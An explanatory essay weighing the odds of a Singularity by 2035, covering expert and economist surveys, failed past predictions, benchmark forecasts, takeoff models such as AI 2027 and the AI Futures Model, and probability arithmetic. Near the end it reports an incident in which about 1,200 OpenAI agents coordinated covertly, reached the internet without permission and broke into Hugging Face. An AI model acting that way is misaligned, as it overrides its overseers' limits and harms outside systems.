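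*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of results from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. This would meet the definition of a narrow Singularity or come very close.

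Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.3% a year around 2030 and 3.5% around 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the AI experts' figures as 3.7% and 5.3%. At 5.3% a year, an economy doubles in a little over 13 years. These rates are closer to the American boom after the Second World War, when growth averaged about 4% a year, than to a Singularity.

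Economists explained their main forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy, shortages of infrastructure and the gradual spread of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than how soon such AI would exist. For these forecasters, the delay between AI's arrival and its economic effects is a more important reason for doubt than the arrival date.

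There is some reason to discount the conditional answers, because people who think a scenario very unlikely may not work through all of its consequences, and the survey's instructions reminded them that regulation or social norms could delay the use of AI. For growth to be 3.5% after machines can do years of research in days, those delays would have to cancel nearly all of the benefit for two decades. That may be right, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that factories and clinical trials would still be unfinished in 2035. Forecasts for the rapid scenario also varied widely, and some were for much faster growth than the median.

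### Who thinks 2035 is unlikely

The best evidence on a Singularity in the broad sense comes from a Forecasting Research Institute question about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups gave level 9 a little under a one-in-four chance.

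A Singularity in the broad sense would belong at level 10, or at least high in level 9. If only level 10 counts, these groups consider it unlikely by 2040, and so even less likely by 2035. The experts give levels 9 and 10 together a 35% chance by 2040. But estimates have been rising: among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average level went up by 0.39 in nine months and the experts' by 0.20.

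In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the same panel, Murphy and colleagues asked 339 experts what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. The rapid scenario received 23%. This is not the probability that the scenario will happen, since a panelist who was 90% sure of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the others to choose a different scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally described the result as a probability, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

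AI company leaders are the most prominent group to disagree with the panels. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei as saying in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, and he was about 100% sure that it would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. His second forecast puts superintelligence five years before 2035, but the date in his first has already passed without any system that could match skilled people across all intellectual work. These leaders know what their companies are building, which outside panels don't, but they benefit when investors believe that AGI is near.

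Researchers in the Cybernews survey were more cautious about superintelligence than about AGI. Only 5.9% thought that AI far better than the best human experts already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough. Yet 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, and 21.4% expected this within two years. Many of them evidently don't think superintelligence is close once such a loop starts.

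Most of the economists and the institute's experts and superforecasters therefore think a broad Singularity around 2035 is unlikely, and most of AI Impacts' researchers probably do too. Metaculus users and AI Digest's volunteers, however, do not generally think human-level AI is unlikely by then. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also expects human-level AI much sooner than the panels do. The evidence is too thin to say what most forecasters think about a Singularity in the narrow sense.

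### Dates that passed

Several past predictions came too early, which is another reason to doubt 2035. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The same year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky's prediction of 2021 also failed. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that is nearly over.

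Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". No Singularity had happened by 2016. The condition in his title makes the prediction hard to judge, since he could say that nobody made the concentrated, well-funded effort he had in mind.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 has a more explicit derivation. In his 2005 book, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people would perform about 10²⁶. He then extended the trend in the price of computing. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's purchases would provide

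10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second,

a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered that a profound enough change to call it the Singularity.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billionfold advantage over all human brains, and the hardware trend gives no reason to prefer that multiple. He expected a year's new computers to match all human brains by the early 2030s, but didn't think that was enough for a Singularity. If he had chosen a thousandfold advantage, the same trend would have given a date in the 2030s. Like Yudkowsky's 2021, Kurzweil's date comes from hardware trends, so it isn't independent evidence against 2035, although people often cite it as the cautious alternative.

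Some critics suspect that futurists choose dates that let them live to see the event. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who noticed the pattern, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Ray Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by comparing the dates of 95 predictions of human-level AI with each predictor's remaining life expectancy. The dates did not cluster just before the predictors could expect to die.

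Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years away, whenever people made them, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A date that far off is near enough to be exciting but can't soon be proved wrong. Today's cautious forecasts fit this pattern better than those that expect AI soon. AI Impacts' date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and the institute's date of 2050 is 24 years away, while 2030 is only four.

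Repeated failures to predict when human-level AI will arrive should lower confidence in anyone's exact date, but they don't show that it is still far off, since every predicted date that comes before its arrival has to be wrong. How the forecasts change over time is more informative. If AI were always 20 years away, the predicted date would get a year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys it has instead become earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, though researchers could be overreacting to chatbots.

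### Forecasts that were too low

Panels have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had since scored 33%, about five years earlier than expected. Domain experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

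The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader pointed out below the article, the relevant set had only 15 problems, so small advances look large. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The new model therefore added two problems to those that some AI could already solve, though the forecast was still too low.

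METR's time horizons are a less erratic measure. METR gives AI systems software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates how long a task is when a system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

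The panel's longer forecast looks even more doubtful. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Going from three hours and six minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take until about February 2027 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, or until September 2026 at the pace since 2024 of one every three months. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply, or to meet a barrier that earlier models had not reached.

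It is much less clear how far this should move a forecast of human-level AI. METR's tasks are software work that it can score, and a system that completes 80% of them still fails one in five. A job also includes unclear instructions, other people, and goals that change halfway through. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models' 50% horizons had already reached that limit this spring. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon well beyond 16 hours. The trend may continue, but METR would need longer tasks to confirm it.

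Forecasters who expect rapid progress have a better record on benchmarks, though not a perfect one. Epoch AI checked what AI Digest's volunteers had predicted for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
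| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue result is the most surprising of these. A group unusually confident about AI underestimated what customers would pay for it by almost half, even though sceptics often say that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in usefulness. Some of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the questionnaire, but most forecasts would still have been too low with the right figure.

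Good short-term predictions don't show that someone is right about the 2030s. Among AI Digest's volunteers, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later, though the difference was too small to mean much. A person can predict benchmark scores accurately and still believe the benchmarks measure little of what a human-level AI would need. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Their dates for AGI differ by decades, largely because they disagree about what benchmarks measure.

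The record also doesn't show which kind of expert to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and subject specialists' 2022 answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate. The superforecasters have since changed their minds considerably about AI. In the 2022 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, their median estimate was only a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by 2048. Their answers this spring imply about 40% by 2047, although for a definition that leaves out robotics and sets a much higher standard for professional work.

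## Which combinations of assumptions lead to 2035

People who answer surveys rarely show how they arrived at a date. Several groups have built models that calculate a date starting from today's AI, so anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves. In all these models, AI takes over more of the research as it improves, which makes research faster. The models differ mainly in how they calculate when AI will be good enough to take over, and in how much faster research then goes.

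### Two models that start from the brain

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE estimate how much computing it would take to train AGI by comparing it with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast that also reviews earlier methods, both divide software and chip research into many tasks. They assume a gap in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. As AI crosses this gap, it does more of the research, which makes software more efficient and raises effective compute further. GATE also models the wider economy, whose growth pays for more AI.

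Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching that level takes four years, even with no help from AI. If the comparison with the brain underestimates the requirement by a factor of a thousand, it takes seven years. If effective compute only triples each year, the original 10,000-fold increase takes more than eight years.

Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034, which would leave at most two years for a Singularity by the end of 2035. Neither model helps much in deciding whether two years would be enough, because their developers don't claim that the models describe progress after full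 automation well.

### 118 years of research in 13 months

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) focus on that later period in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stays fixed. For each stage after that, they estimate how long people would need without AI and how many times faster AI would make the work.

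A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer, and the company can use 5% of its computers to run 30 copies for each human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect overall coding to go about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time people would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
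|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no more work is needed | March 2027 |
| AI that does the best human researcher's job, but faster | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| AI far better at AI research than any person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| AI far better than the best person at every intellectual task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The first stage would take almost ten months at a constant speed-up of 5 and two months at a constant 25. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 during the stage, and their simulation gives a median of about four months. By their central estimates, AI does 118 years of human research in 13 months.

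The result depends most on the speed-up continuing to rise. If it stopped at 25, the last two stages would take more than four and a half years. The estimates of human time are also very uncertain. For the last stage, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 acknowledging that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes one way research could go 2,500 times faster. AI would have to choose experiments ten times better than people do, learn five times as much from each, avoid the mistakes that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be remarkable, but a Singularity by 2035 doesn't require the full speedup. If AI achieved only the square root of each factor, research would still go 50 times faster, and the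 last stage would take less than two years instead of 95.

### The shape of a curve

*AI 2027* used a separate model to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for AI to take over coding. The result depended on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time (exponential growth) or less time than the last ("superexponential" growth, in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date). With median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 under exponential growth and in January 2027 under superexponential growth.

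The best-known criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic reply, explains that much of the critique concerns the lack of justification for the superexponential curve. Lifland revised the model in June 2025, but titotal (2025) wrote in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that most of the objections still stood. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the challenge but objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

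The AI Futures Project defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but a weak reason to expect that by 2027.

The project itself later found other problems. The *AI 2027* model had assumed that software does not get harder to improve, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. In the replacement model of December 2025, the superhuman coder arrives almost five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in chips and staff adds about one year, a limited supply of computing power for experiments adds another, and revised settings account for the rest. December 2031 is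 still four years before the end of 2035.

### Coding first, then judgement

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it does all the research and improves itself. The inputs include growth in chips and staff, METR's time horizons, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

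The shape of the time-horizon curve still affects the first stage more than almost anything else. Kokotajlo found that switching to an exponential curve delayed the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034, but using the faster recent doubling time brought it back to 2030.

The later stages depend mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, it doesn't. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would then take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the rest, AI can still reach superintelligence with the help of new chips, but more slowly. After adjusting for factors the model omits, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding and a 60% chance within three years.

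The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the arrival dates earlier, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The table combines that update with the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April dates in the last two rows apply the update's shift of about a year and a half.

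| Median date | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding: Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| AI does all coding: Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks: Kokotajlo | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks: Lifland | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

The last two rows use a higher standard than human-level AI as defined here. Both forecasters have changed their estimates by much more than this in the past. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025.

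In August, the dates moved slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead, relies less on time horizons. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift at which AI can do all the coding, and D the doubling time, the wait is

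D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast today (u = 2), that U is 20, and that the doubling time D is five months. These values give a wait of 21 months, ending in May 2028. If the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030. If AI makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast today, the top of the range in a METR study, it moves to spring 2029. With both changes, it would be early 2032.

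The main evidence for a short doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Even if those reports are too high, uplift was rising quickly unless the bias also grew during that time.

Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident now because extrapolations from uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue gave him nearly the same date. The three extrapolations aren't fully independent, since he chose the settings for all of them and each extends a recent period of very fast growth. He and his co-authors admit they may have subconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views. They also found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario.

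### A simpler model, and a slower one

A researcher at METR, Thomas Kwa, objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 settings and that one of them, which determines whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight settings and no time horizons. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, L the number of human researchers, C the amount of computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

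dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. When the automated share f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing power contribute to research, and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve. With all three near the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times as much labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast, so growth in computing power contributes more than the extra labour per task.

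In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by 2032. The date depends most on β and on how much better AI must get to take over more tasks. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Most of the experts and researchers surveyed expect human-level AI later than that, so they must expect a stall or deliberate slowdown, or doubt that the trends measure the right abilities.

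Automation by 2032 does not lead to a Singularity in this model. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start, and nine years at that pace would multiply it by about two million by 2035. Most simulations multiply it by between a thousand and ten million over the same period, which is equivalent to between four and ten years of progress at the starting pace. Research output rises several hundredfold or more, but software also becomes harder to improve, which offsets nearly all of the increase.

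Kwa made the model cautious on purpose. In it, AI never takes over the last few tasks and never develops better research taste than people, and he warns that progress could be much faster if it did. His result shows that someone can expect automated research by 2032 and still not expect a Singularity by 2035.

### Thirty years of research: an illustration

The following assumptions are only an illustration. Human-level AI arrives at the start of 2032 and thinks 50 times as fast as a person. A Singularity in the narrow sense requires as much progress as people alone would make in 30 years. For comparison, the first two stages in *AI 2027* add up to 23 years. The research speed-up depends on how much research time goes to waiting for experiments.

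| Share of research time spent waiting | Constant research speed-up | Lag | Date of the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 2.1 years | early 2034 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 6.5 years | mid-2038 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 15 years | 2047 |

Only the first case meets the 2035 date. To finish 30 years of research in the four years available, AI must speed up research at least 7.5 times, so waiting must take up less than 12% of those 30 years.

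The 30-year requirement matters as much as the speed-up. At 14.5 times the human pace, a year's advances would take 25 days, so someone who defined a Singularity by pace alone could say it began as soon as the AI started work. Requiring 30 years of progress rules out a burst that ends after a few weeks, but nobody knows how many years the definition should require. The next table gives the constant speed-up needed to finish by the end of 2035 for other amounts of research and AI arrival dates.

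| Research needed, at the human pace | AI arrives at the start of 2030 | Start of 2032 | Start of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 30 years | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 100 years | 17 | 25 | 50 |

A speed-up of 14.5 is enough in five of these nine cases, 4.6 in two and 2.0 in only one. If AI arrives in 2034 and 30 years of research are needed, the research finishes a few weeks after the deadline even with a speed-up of 14.5.

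Compounding can bring the Singularity forward. If the speed-up starts at 4.6 and doubles with every ten years' worth of progress, the first ten years' worth of research takes about 19 months, the next ten about nine and the last ten less than five. The Singularity then comes in September 2034 instead of mid-2038. If the speed-up doubles only with every 20 years' worth of progress, it comes in January 2036. If the speed-up starts at 2.0 and doubles with every ten years' worth, the Singularity still doesn't come until 2038.

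But faster thinking alone can't produce this compounding. If a fifth of the original time is still spent waiting for experiments, the speed-up can't exceed 5, and 30 years of research take at least six years. For the speed-up to keep doubling, each new system must also reduce the waiting, by choosing better experiments or making them shorter. The middle case therefore leads to 2035 only if better AI researchers need much less testing, and a high r in past research doesn't guarantee that.

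### From dates to a probability

Suppose there is a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2032 and, if it does, a 30% chance that a narrow Singularity follows within three years. The chance of a Singularity by the end of 2035 is then at least 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

The probability is "at least" 15% because this calculation omits some ways of reaching a Singularity by 2035. Human-level AI that arrives in 2030 could lead to one by then even if the lag is five years, and AI that arrives in 2034 could do so if the lag is under a year. The next illustration includes these cases.

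| Arrival of human-level AI | Chance of arrival then | Longest lag counted | Chance of a lag that short | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 30% | 5 years | 45% | 13.5% |
| 2031–2032 | 20% | 3 years | 30% | 6% |
| 2033–2034 | 10% | 1 year | 15% | 1.5% |

The total is 21%, well above 15% even though the arrival dates and lags are consistent with the original assumptions.

The 30% in the first calculation has to be the chance of a short lag *given* an early arrival. Estimating the two chances separately and multiplying them will probably give the wrong answer, because some of the same things cause both. If AI is already greatly speeding up research, human-level AI will probably arrive earlier and improve faster afterwards. For example, in 17% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, improvements in research taste alone make successive doublings of the research speed-up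 shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Among simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, that share is 35%.

Kokotajlo suspects that if human-level AI takes longer to arrive, progress afterwards might be extremely fast because companies will have far more chips by then. Progress might be slower if it arrives early, because the AI might be so expensive to run that few copies could work on research.

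Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions gives too low a result if the conditions tend to occur together. If four conditions each have a 60% chance and are independent, the chance of all four is 13%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 60%. For conditions such as a large speed advantage, little waiting and strong compounding, the chance is somewhere in between, because an AI with excellent research judgement would make all of them more likely.

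Lifland's figures give a higher probability than the first example. His April median for automated coding is mid-2030, and in December he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years. If the lag doesn't depend on when automated coding arrives, there is at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by mid-2033. That may be slightly too high, because the August version of the model accounts for the time needed to train each new system and gives a somewhat slower takeoff.

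For a Singularity in the broad sense, the same calculation must also include the chance that the physical economy follows in time. Only cases where human-level AI arrives early and the physical economy follows soon after add much to the probability.

### Pauses and calls for pacing

All these calculations assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible. Its forecasters were not consistent about this before. The actual chance of a forecast development happening by 2035 is therefore lower than their figures, by an amount that depends on politics and on how companies respond to accidents.

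Some AI companies slowed down in 2026. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it paused the training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

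A pause of a few weeks makes almost no difference to the illustration, where the fastest case reaches a Singularity nearly two years before the deadline, but longer delays would matter much more. If human-level AI arrives a year later, at the start of 2033, the speed-up needed to complete 30 years of research by the deadline rises from 7.5 to 10. With a two-year delay, it rises to 15. A constant speed-up of 14.5 would still meet the deadline after a one-year delay but narrowly miss it after a two-year delay. A speed-up that starts at 4.6 and doubles with every ten years' worth of progress would complete the research in September 2035 after a one-year delay and in September 2036 after a two-year delay.

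Slowing research after human-level AI arrives could have the same effect. If a government halved the pace of research in the fastest case, the lag would grow from 2.1 years to 4.1, and the Singularity would come in early 2036.

In the probability example, a one-year delay leaves at most two years for the rest of the lag, and a two-year delay leaves at most one. If the chances of the rest being that short are 20% and 10%, the original 15% falls to 10% with a one-year delay and 5% with a two-year delay. Someone who gives a 50% chance to no delay, 30% to one year and 20% to two would get an overall probability of 11.5%.

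A pause in AI training might delay a Singularity by less time than the pause lasts. If companies keep buying chips while training stops, they can run more experiments and larger training runs when it resumes. A pause at one company also does little to slow its competitors. A limit on computing power would be harder to make up for. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates training runs partly so that its developers can estimate the effect of such limits.

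The AI Futures Project also supports slowing down. In July it published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and in August it proposed ways to pace American AI companies. According to a reader's comment below the August forecast, AI development in the plan's accompanying scenario pauses at about the level of top human experts, and some of the largest benefits begin to appear in the late 2030s. If governments adopted such a plan, human-level AI could arrive by 2032 without a Singularity by 2035, even if one were technically possible.
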